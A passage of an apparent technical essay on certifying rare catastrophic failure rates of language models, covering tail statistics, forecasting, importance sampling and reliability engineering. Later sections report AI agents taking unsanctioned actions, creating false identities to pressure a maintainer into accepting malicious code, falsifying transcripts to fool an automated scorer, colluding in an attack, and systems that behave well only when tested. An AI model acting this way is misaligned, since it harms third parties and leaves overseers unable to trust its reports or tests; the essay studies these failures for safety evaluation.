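Here σ sets the scale of the excesses and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes exponential decay, e^(−y/σ). If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy. The variance is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the mean, and therefore CVaR, is infinite when ξ ≥ 1.

Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, state the resulting formulas. With r = P(L > u)/α and r at least 1,

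VaR ≈ u + σ(r^ξ − 1)/ξ,

CVaR ≈ u + (σ/(1 − ξ)) · (1 + (r^ξ − 1)/ξ).

At ξ = 0, the expression (r^ξ − 1)/ξ becomes ln r.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 sampled losses exceed u = $1 million, and the fitted scale is σ = $1 million. The table gives the estimated CVaR for four values of ξ.

| ξ | α = 0.01 | α = 0.0001 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 14 | 50 |
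| 0.5 | 3.0 | 39 | 399 |

The shape parameter ξ hardly affects the CVaR estimate at α = 0.01, where the sample contains 100 tail losses, but changes it by a factor of 85 at α = 0.000001. A sample of 100 excesses doesn't determine ξ well. In large samples, the standard error of the estimated ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k for k excesses. With k = 100 and ξ = 0.25 this is 0.125, so a 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.5. A higher estimate of ξ tends to come with a lower estimate of σ, which narrows the range of CVaR estimates a little, but the CVaR at α = 0.000001 could still be anywhere from about 14 to 300.

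These figures are also calculated as if the excesses followed the generalized Pareto curve exactly. At any finite threshold they follow it only approximately. This biases the estimate because the curve deviates from the true tail and because fitting it to such data distorts ξ and σ. Raising the threshold reduces both errors but leaves fewer excesses to fit. Troop and colleagues instead estimate how fast the tail approaches the generalized Pareto curve, use this to calculate both biases, and subtract them. The developer can then set a lower threshold and use more of the data.

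They tested the correction on 15 heavy-tailed distributions at α = 0.002, with 1,000 simulated samples of up to 50,000 observations each. The corrected estimator had a lower typical error than both the uncorrected one and empirical CVaR, except in a few cases with 5,000 observations. Its 95% confidence interval is exact only in the limit of large samples. At 50,000 observations, the interval contained the true CVaR about 95% of the time for most of the distributions, but only 73% of the time for one whose tail approaches the Pareto curve slowly.

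The expected number of tail observations, αn, ranged from 10 in the smallest of these samples to 100 in the largest. The theorem behind the interval also lets αn grow without limit. The results from these samples and the theorem therefore support the method as a better way to average a tail that the sample contains, but they give much less support to the last column of the table, where αn is 0.01.

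The method also needs losses that vary continuously. It has no curve to extend when losses take only three values, as in the running example, or when the model never fails in the test.

### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a failure is yes/no, its probability can vary continuously from query to query, because a language model usually samples its answers at random. A query that produces a refusal on one try may produce a harmful answer one time in 10,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p. They estimate p for each test query, then extrapolate from the highest values to predict how high p will get across the number of queries expected in deployment.

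The extrapolation uses the score ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and can take any value. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries above each score, fit a straight line, and extend it. A straight line on this plot means an exponential tail, so they are assuming that the previous method's ξ is 0 on the transformed scale. If that assumption is right, fixing ξ removes most of that method's uncertainty.

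For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The straight line implies that the exponent halves with every tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 then has a probability of at least 0.01, one in 100,000 at least 0.1, and one in a million at least 0.32. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly show no failures.

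The VaR of p at α = 1/n is the value that p exceeds on one query in n. Jones and colleagues use it to forecast the highest p among n deployment queries. They use the same line to forecast how many queries will have a p above a fixed threshold, and the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once.

In their main experiment, they sent automatically generated requests for dangerous chemical and biological information to two Claude models and the base models behind them. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For efficiency, p was usually the probability of one particular harmful answer, which they could calculate without sampling. This is lower than the total probability of a harmful answer.

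The straight-line forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The straight-line forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while the normal-curve forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

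Forecasts of how many queries exceed a fixed p were more accurate, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude. Forecasts of the chance of at least one failure extrapolated the furthest, from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000, and were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues estimated p by sampling many answers to each query and checking them for a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. They also forecast how often a system prompt would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. For questions where no tested prompt had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, the forecast of the highest p was off by an average of 0.19 orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from how it acts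 on a real task.

In all these experiments, test and deployment queries came from the same source. The forecasts also come without a margin of error, although they depend on just ten scores.

### Where the straight line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was an answer beginning with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest p was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In a case they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast for one small model from 250 prompts to 2,050, about eight times as many, was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

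Their analysis separates three sources of error. The first is noise in the ten highest scores, which tends to push the forecast upwards because the method plots the highest of M test scores as if one query in M + 1 exceeded it. On the logarithmic scale of the fit, that score is on average about 1.8 times rarer than that. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Another source is curvature. If the true tail bends away from the fitted line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction.

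The most dangerous error comes from types of input that are missing from the test. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a type that is likely to cause failure. A test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the ten highest scores describe only the other prompts. A deployment with a million prompts would include about 100 of them. A curve fitted to the test scores can't account for these failures unless scores on common prompts happen to carry information about rare ones.

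Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. The training lowers risk scores but never raises them directly, so that the model doesn't become predictable by getting worse. The method cut the squared error on new tasks by a factor of about 60 in a game where a language model must keep a password secret. A version that changes the model as little as possible cut it by a median factor of 3.3 on the toxic prompts. Training can act directly on rare kinds of input only if the large task set contains them.

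### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common enough to observe. The developer samples from a proposal distribution Q, under which failures are more likely than under the original distribution P, and gives each draw x the weight P(x)/Q(x). The average of the weights, counting zero for draws without a failure, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under P.

If the probability of failure is one in a million, ordinary sampling needs about 100 million draws to estimate it within 10%. Importance sampling needs only 100 draws for the same precision if half the draws from its proposal distribution are failures and every failure has the same weight.

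But suppose 90% of the true failure probability comes from a kind of failure that the proposal distribution almost never produces. Those 100 draws would then give an estimate of one in ten million, with a small apparent error. The estimator is still unbiased, because rare draws with huge weights make up the difference on average, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an underestimate.

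Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with estimates based on a model's activations. They used both to estimate how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a given token as the most likely next token. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight known distributions, such as English words or fragments of code.

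Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² inputs per distribution, about 4.3 billion, to find the true probabilities. They then chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling. One importance-sampling method changes the probability of each input token separately, favouring those that raise the model's score for the target. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

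### Estimates from activations

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the better of the two activation methods, needs no example of the rare output. It records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the n² combinations would produce the target token. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion synthetic cases. The other activation method fits a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

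Both importance-sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, while the normal curve did barely better than always guessing the best constant. The random walk did better on the larger models. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation methods, because finding a failing input can be much harder than estimating how many exist. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives that hash's probability.

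The ranking depends on how they scored the estimates. Their error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often gave, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A developer who doesn't know the true probabilities can't make that adjustment.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without it. The importance-sampling estimates for the rarest tokens often collapsed to zero, and activation methods did better. They also added their own activation method, based on multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each with probability 1/10 given the one before. At each stage the method keeps the activations closest to producing the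 target, copies them, and randomly varies the copies using a distribution fitted to ordinary activations.

Their method had less bias than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, their method did better on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, which is the relevant comparison for a developer worried about catastrophic failures. However, overestimating on this benchmark doesn't guarantee that the method will err on the safe side elsewhere.

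At 10⁻⁹ even the "true" probabilities are rough, because only about four cases are expected in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Multilevel splitting may also find activations that correspond to no actual text. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not a certification.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Filters can easily block a single bad token, so estimates for complete answers matter more. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a harmful answer to a fixed query. It shows that testing one answer per query can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next token, but when 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful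 answer.

Their proposal distribution is the same model with its activations shifted so that it complies more often. Importance sampling with this shifted model needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from ordinary sampling, and they report estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples. Such small values are hard to verify because the reference estimates used only 10,000 samples. At a probability of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average, and 37% of the time they contain none.

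Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a query's probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is little help in estimating the others. They combine their estimates with extreme value theory to forecast risk on unseen queries. Their method measures harm directly, instead of using single fixed answers as most of Jones and colleagues' experiments did.

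In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without a separate proposal model, and periodically move their sampling budget towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

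### Guarantees and the assumptions behind them

The certificates from earlier sections hold for a stated sample size and need no assumption about the tail of a bounded loss. The estimates in this section cover much rarer failures, but most have no such guarantee.

| Method | What it relies on | Guarantee for a finite sample |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures in n tests | Independent draws from the deployment distribution | Yes, down to a failure rate of about 3/n |
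| Peaks over threshold | A generalized Pareto tail | No |
| Straight-line forecast | An exponential tail of scores, and no missing kinds of query | No |
| Importance sampling | A proposal that reaches every kind of failure | Only with a known limit on the weights |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | Independence of two parts of the activations | No |
| Multilevel splitting of activations | An accurate fitted distribution of activations | No |

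Importance sampling comes closest to certifying a rare failure rate. If a developer could prove that the proposal distribution makes every possible failure at least 1,000 times more likely, the original failure rate would be at most a thousandth of the proposal's. Then 2,995 draws from the proposal without a failure would certify an original rate of at most one in a million at 95% confidence. Sampling can't establish that premise, because the proposal rarely produces the failures that would violate it.

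The developer can drop the premise by drawing each whole answer from the original model half the time and from the proposal otherwise, so that no weight exceeds 2. The guarantee then covers failures that the proposal misses, but detecting those takes twice as many draws as ordinary testing. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models at every token. This keeps the weights finite, but if the models are mixed equally, the largest possible weight doubles with each token.

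### Checking a forecast against later data

Later data can show that a forecast is wrong. The simplest check compares the highest score among N new queries with the forecast for one query in N. This comparison is noisy because, in 90% of cases, the rarity of the highest score is between one in N/3 and one in 20N. Schwarzer and Niekum also use the lower ranks, comparing the j-th highest of N scores with the forecast for one query in N/j.

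Counting the new queries above a threshold tests the forecast more precisely. If the forecast is that one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.1, a million new queries should contain about 100 of them, and 150 would be strong evidence that the forecast is too low. The binomial bound then uses the count to bound the true fraction without relying on the straight-line fit.

Jones and colleagues suggest running such checks continuously during deployment, which would also reveal gradual changes in what users ask. The developer also has to measure p for the new queries. Sampling many answers only for queries that look risky saves effort but misses some risky ones. A million queries can test a forecast for one in 10,000 well, but can barely test a forecast for one in a million. A forecast for one in a billion still depends on the shape of the line.

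## What a tail-risk certificate says about catastrophic outputs

A developer who has certified a tail average still has to work out how many catastrophes it permits. Suppose the certificate limits CVaR at level α to c, for a loss that can't exceed B, and call an output catastrophic if its loss reaches B. As long as c is below B, the inequality linking CVaR to exceedance probabilities limits the probability of a catastrophe to αc/B. Expected values add up even when outputs are related, so N uses of the system cause on average at most

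Nαc/B

catastrophes. The table applies this to a service with a billion uses and a certificate of c = 0.1B.

| | α = 0.001 | α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible probability of a catastrophe per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Highest expected number in a billion uses | 100,000 | 100 |
| Clean tests needed for the certificate, at 95% confidence | 30,000 | 30 million |

A system reaches these limits if a tenth of its worst fraction α of outputs are catastrophic and all its other outputs are harmless. A system with no catastrophic outputs can have the same CVaR.

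By the zero-failure rule, n clean tests limit the expected number of catastrophes in N uses to about 3N/n at 95% confidence, whatever α and c are. To lower this limit to one, the developer needs three clean tests for every use. If even one catastrophe is unacceptable, the developer needs more. For example, keeping the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses below 1% requires a failure rate of about 10⁻¹¹, which takes 300 billion clean tests to certify.

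### The number of tests

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical systems in airliners fail catastrophically less than once in 10⁹ hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The paper also shows that an observer who has seen a program run for t hours without failure, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. By the same formula, after 30 million tests without a catastrophe, there is only a 3% chance that the next billion uses will pass without one.

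Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate how long a tester would wait for the first failure of a system that fails once in 10⁹ ten-hour flights. The average wait is 1.1 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They find one exception, a system that seldom receives an input but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for one copy falls to 16 days.

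A chatbot doesn't qualify for this exception. Each test takes about as much computation as each use, so more computing power allows more uses as well as more tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that once simulated tests are easy to run, the main doubt is about the test equipment and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. For language models the oracle is usually an automatic scorer, and even rare scorer errors can invalidate a certificate for a narrow tail.

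They also reject the idea that statistical testing stops working at some fixed failure rate, such as 10⁻⁴. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for. For example, *Certified Control* (2021) estimates that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. That distance is feasible for a large fleet but not for a few prototypes.

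Repairing each failure as it appears helps less and less, because frequent faults show up first and later repairs remove rarer ones. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 repairs and only 1/70 after 130. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who retrains a model can't simply count the old model's failure-free tests toward the new model's total.

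### Evidence other than test counts

Bayesian methods let an assessor combine test results with other reasons for trusting a system. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor doesn't need a complete prior distribution. They state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and report the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives an explicit formula for the lowest probability that a system will handle its next m inputs without failure.

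Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any tests, that a system's catastrophe rate is at most 10⁻¹⁰. Their formula gives these guaranteed probabilities of a billion uses without a catastrophe:

| Clean tests | Lowest probability consistent with the prior belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% |
| 30 million | 82.5% |
| 3 billion | 89.5% |

Almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief, and 30 million tests add one percentage point. Littlewood and Strigini likewise concluded that an observer who wants very high assurance must start with very strong beliefs, and that these beliefs need a scientific foundation. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a large neural network.

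A system's structure can supply some of the missing evidence. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable design reduces the assessment to simple arithmetic. In one such design, a complex channel fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a second channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the assessor assigns a probability q that the simple channel contains a fault, and the doubts about the two channels are unrelated, the probability that both fail on an input is at most pq. With p = 0.0001 and q = 0.001, that bound is one in ten million.

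For an AI agent, the simple channel could be a rule outside the model that blocks payments above a limit. The NASA paper *Design for Validation* states the general principle that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities nobody can determine accurately. The approach suits actions that a simple rule can recognize, but not harmful advice, which no such rule can pick out of ordinary text.

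A developer can also release a system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method by Bishop and colleagues called confidence bootstrapping, in which failure-free operation at one stage supports a larger next stage. Staged release doesn't make a failure-free record more likely, but it lets the developer stop after the first failure rather than after many. This helps a lot if the harm from each failure is limited, but it doesn't help if even one failure is unacceptable.

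Operating records also need enough detail to support the claim. Salako and Muhammad consider a vehicle's safety monitor that can brake needlessly or fail to brake. They show that if the log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, even using it cautiously can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. A log that doesn't record severity raises a similar concern for CVaR.

### Changed conditions

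A certificate still holds in a weaker form if deployment has the same kinds of cases as testing but in different proportions. Suppose no case becomes more than r times as common as it was in testing, where r is at most 1/α. If CVaR at level α is at most c in testing, then CVaR at level rα is at most c in deployment. The proof uses the dual form of CVaR, in which an adversary at level rα can multiply each probability by at most 1/(rα). The change from testing to deployment multiplies each probability by at most r, so the combined factor is at most 1/α, which the original certificate already covers.

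The limit on catastrophes rises by the same factor r. For the certificate at α = 0.000001, a tenfold shift raises the limit from 100 to 1,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. At r = 1,000,000, the largest shift the dual form covers, the limit is 100 million in a billion. The certificate is still valid at that shift, but it limits only the average loss in deployment.

The certificate does not limit catastrophes from kinds of input that never occurred in testing. If one use in 10,000 is of a new kind and every such use ends in catastrophe, a billion uses add 100,000 catastrophes to the 100 that the certificate allows. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, writing that its reliability varies considerably from one user to another and that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

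The best response is to draw test cases from live traffic and repeat the certification as the traffic changes. The certificate then describes recent conditions, but it still doesn't cover new kinds of input that appear later, so the developer also needs a way to detect unfamiliar inputs and handle them separately.

### Ten incidents in 122 runs

An incident in July 2026 shows how much depends on the tested conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models, and in 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

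The measured rate is 8.2%, with an exact binomial 95% interval of 4% to 15%. That rate doesn't describe any one model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took its two unsanctioned actions in a single run, so the other nine runs must have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1% to 15% |
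| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 4% to 15% |

The intervals apply to further runs of these tests under the same conditions. The agents had open internet access, AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI stresses that the public doesn't use the models under these conditions. Reweighting this result can't give a failure rate for ordinary users either, because ordinary use includes many kinds of tasks that the test didn't.

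Even for the tested conditions, the intervals are probably too narrow. They assume independent runs, but some agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left behind.

The incident also shows how a certificate can go out of date. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. Clean runs with those models wouldn't have certified the behaviour of Mythos 5.

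### Users who search for failures

People who want a system to fail choose their inputs deliberately. If they only repeated ordinary requests, the certificate would still apply, because each attempt would be an ordinary use. At a rate of one catastrophe in ten million uses, a person would need about seven million attempts for an even chance of causing one. A skilled attacker needs far fewer, because they can learn from each refusal and reword the request, which may make it much more likely to succeed.

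Attackers can also share inputs that work. Suppose an input has a probability of 10⁻¹² in the test distribution but makes up 0.01% of uses after someone publishes it. It is then 100 million times as common, while a certificate at α = 0.000001 covers an increase of at most a factor of one million. If the input reliably causes a catastrophe, a billion uses will include 100,000 catastrophes.

A developer can respond by certifying attacks instead of inputs. Each test case is then a complete attack by a person or program with a fixed budget, and the loss records whether the attack succeeded. If about 3,000 independent attacks all fail, the developer can certify a success rate of at most 0.1%, so 10,000 similar attacks would succeed at most ten times on average. The certificate applies only to attackers like those in the test, not to someone with a new technique or a larger budget.

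Searching for failures finds problems that random sampling would miss, but an unsuccessful search doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that the space of inputs may be too large for a search to find every catastrophic behaviour. The developer therefore needs random sampling to bound the failure rate in ordinary use, and attacks to find the inputs that a determined user could use to cause failures.

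### Systems that recognize tests

A test can mislead if the system behaves differently when it detects one. Suppose the system's true failure rate is p, but it recognizes the test and behaves well in a fraction s of the test cases where it would otherwise fail. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − s)p, so a limit on the tested rate has to be divided by 1 − s to give a limit on the true rate. If s is 99%, a certified rate of one in ten million allows one in 100,000 in deployment, or 10,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. If s is 100%, the certificate puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

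The dual form does not protect against a system that recognizes tests. It covers changes in how common each case is, but such a system has a different loss on the same case when it is not being tested.

The evidence from 2026 is incomplete. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional test, and it describes its analysis so far as mixed. A cyber evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 provides clearer evidence that agents reason about how they will be scored. During the evaluation, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts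 and looked for ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified passages, all small in scale.

Neither investigation measured s. But METR's finding raises a second problem for certificates, which are only as reliable as the recorded losses. The developer has to record those losses where the system can't change them.

The hardest case is a scheming system, meaning one that hides its aims until it has an opportunity to act on them. If such a system recognizes every test, it passes them all, just as a safe system would, so an assessor who starts with a 3% probability of scheming still has 3% after a billion clean tests. The essay *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* estimates that the probability would be about 3% if several other kinds of evidence turned out favourably. It argues that a developer would then still need evidence 13 times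 as likely to come from a safe system as from a scheming one, which would reduce the probability to about 0.24%. Ordinary test results can't provide that evidence if the system recognizes every test.

If a model is less capable of deception, developers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by building them from live traffic. They can also estimate s for common, minor failures. If a model misbehaves in 1% of monitored live conversations but only 0.1% of matched tests, s is about 90% for that behaviour. It could be higher for severe failures, since the model may have more reason to hide them.

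### Failures that happen together

Dependence between uses doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes, but it can greatly change how they occur. An average of 100 in a billion uses could mean roughly 100 separate accidents, or a one-in-ten-million chance that all billion uses fail, for example because every copy of the model receives the same faulty update. The certificate is the same in both cases, although society might cope with the first and not the second.

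Dependence between tests is worse, because it makes the certificate itself invalid. Suppose a developer runs a million tests a day for 30 days, and on one day in 1,000 some shared condition causes many copies to fail. There is a 97% chance that the 30 days include no such day. For this kind of failure, the sample size is 30 days, not 30 million tests, so 30 days without one show with 95% confidence only that such days are less than 9.5% of all days.

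A long run of successful tests can even reduce an assessor's confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses a conservative analysis to show that this happens when the prior evidence is weak and test results may be correlated. The run may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that outcomes tend to repeat, so that once failures begin they will also come in long runs.

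The dependence was more active in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but METR reports that about 1,200 of them communicated, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Treating them as 1,200 independent trials would give a participation rate of 58% with a margin of about three percentage points. That margin is meaningless because agents joined after reading what others had written, and the whole incident counts as one event when estimating how often such attacks happen.

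METR also found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, so testing any number of agents one at a time would not have revealed the full risk. The developer could instead treat the whole group as the unit of testing, just as a conversation of many messages can be treated as one unit. But a test with 1,000 agents would then yield only one observation, and 3,000 clean observations would take three million agent runs.

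### Harms that don't fit the loss

Every finite-sample certificate for CVaR needs some limit on extreme losses, but the largest harms may have no natural maximum. A developer can cap the loss at B, so that every greater harm counts as B. The certificate still limits the frequency of such harms to αc/B, but it no longer limits their size. With B set at $1 billion, a $1 trillion accident counts the same as a $1 billion one. A limit on frequency may be all a regulator needs if any harm above B is unacceptable.

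Some harm is spread across many outputs. Suppose each of a billion answers does harm worth a millionth of B, perhaps by making users slightly worse at checking facts. CVaR is then a millionth of B at every α, while the total harm is 1,000 times B. The average loss is a better measure of this kind of harm, together with studies that follow users over time.

Other harms appear too late for the test to record. Code with a hidden weakness may receive a loss of 0 today and cause a breach in two years. A loss also misses harms that its designers didn't think of. AISI says it had never before seen agents target real people with social engineering. A score that recorded only whether an agent solved the challenge would have missed this behavior. More samples can't correct these errors, because the same rule scores every sample.

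### Safety cases and official standards

Developers and regulators increasingly discuss AI risk in terms of safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A tail-risk certificate could be one piece of evidence in such an argument. It would need a stated scope, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists as one of four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence.

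That paper suggests that safety cases for the systems of its time could rest on inability, with evaluations showing that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This argument doesn't require an estimate of how often the model fails. Once a model has the dangerous capability, the argument no longer works and the failure rate matters. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to an inability argument about cyber misuse and expresses confidence in its main claim as a probability. This probability covers doubts about the whole argument, whereas the δ in a certificate covers only the chance of an unlucky sample.

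*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing but recognizes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Regulators have nevertheless approved systems without such a demonstration. *Design for Validation* quotes an official of Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, which certified the Airbus A320, admitting that the agency could not fully verify its conclusions about the aircraft's software.

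Littlewood and Strigini criticized aviation practice for requiring a very low failure probability that nobody could demonstrate, then accepting other evidence instead. They agreed that good engineering practice helps but said it doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable system. AI governance could repeat this pattern. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers catastrophic risks as defined in California law and systemic risks under the EU AI Act, and draws on standards such as ISO 42001. That standard sets requirements for how an organization manages AI but doesn't limit how often a model may fail.

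### Certificates as one layer

Tests are much better at showing that a system is unsafe than at proving that it is safe. If a model produced a catastrophe once in ten million outputs, a test of 1,000 outputs would have only a one in 10,000 chance of containing one, so a single catastrophe in such a test is strong evidence that the true rate is higher. A test of 3,000 outputs has a 95% chance of exposing a model that fails once in 1,000 uses. Requiring a certificate would stop most such models before release at modest cost, even if it couldn't rule out much rarer failures.

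Certificates are also more useful when combined with other safeguards. Suppose a model produces no catastrophic outputs in 30 million tests, which bounds their rate at one in ten million with 95% confidence. The developer then provokes 300 catastrophic outputs in a closed environment, and a separate monitor catches all of them, which bounds its miss rate at 1% with the same confidence. If the monitor catches natural failures at least as reliably, the combined system releases at most one catastrophic output in a billion uses, with at least 90% confidence. Establishing the same bound at 95% confidence by testing the combined system directly would take three billion tests.

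This saving depends on the provoked failures being representative. A monitor may miss the same cases that the model handles badly, especially if the two share training data. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Butler and Finelli also calculate the failure rate of three versions that run once a second and take a majority vote, where each version fails once in a million inputs. The chance of failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the errors are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they aren't.

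Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to share a weakness. In the AISI incident, a human maintainer rejected the malicious code, and general network monitoring raised the alarm. But AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

Restricting what a system can do reduces B. An agent whose bank account holds $1,000 can't lose more than that from the account, however often it fails. A developer may be able to accept many losses of that size, and so could certify a higher failure rate, which takes far fewer tests.
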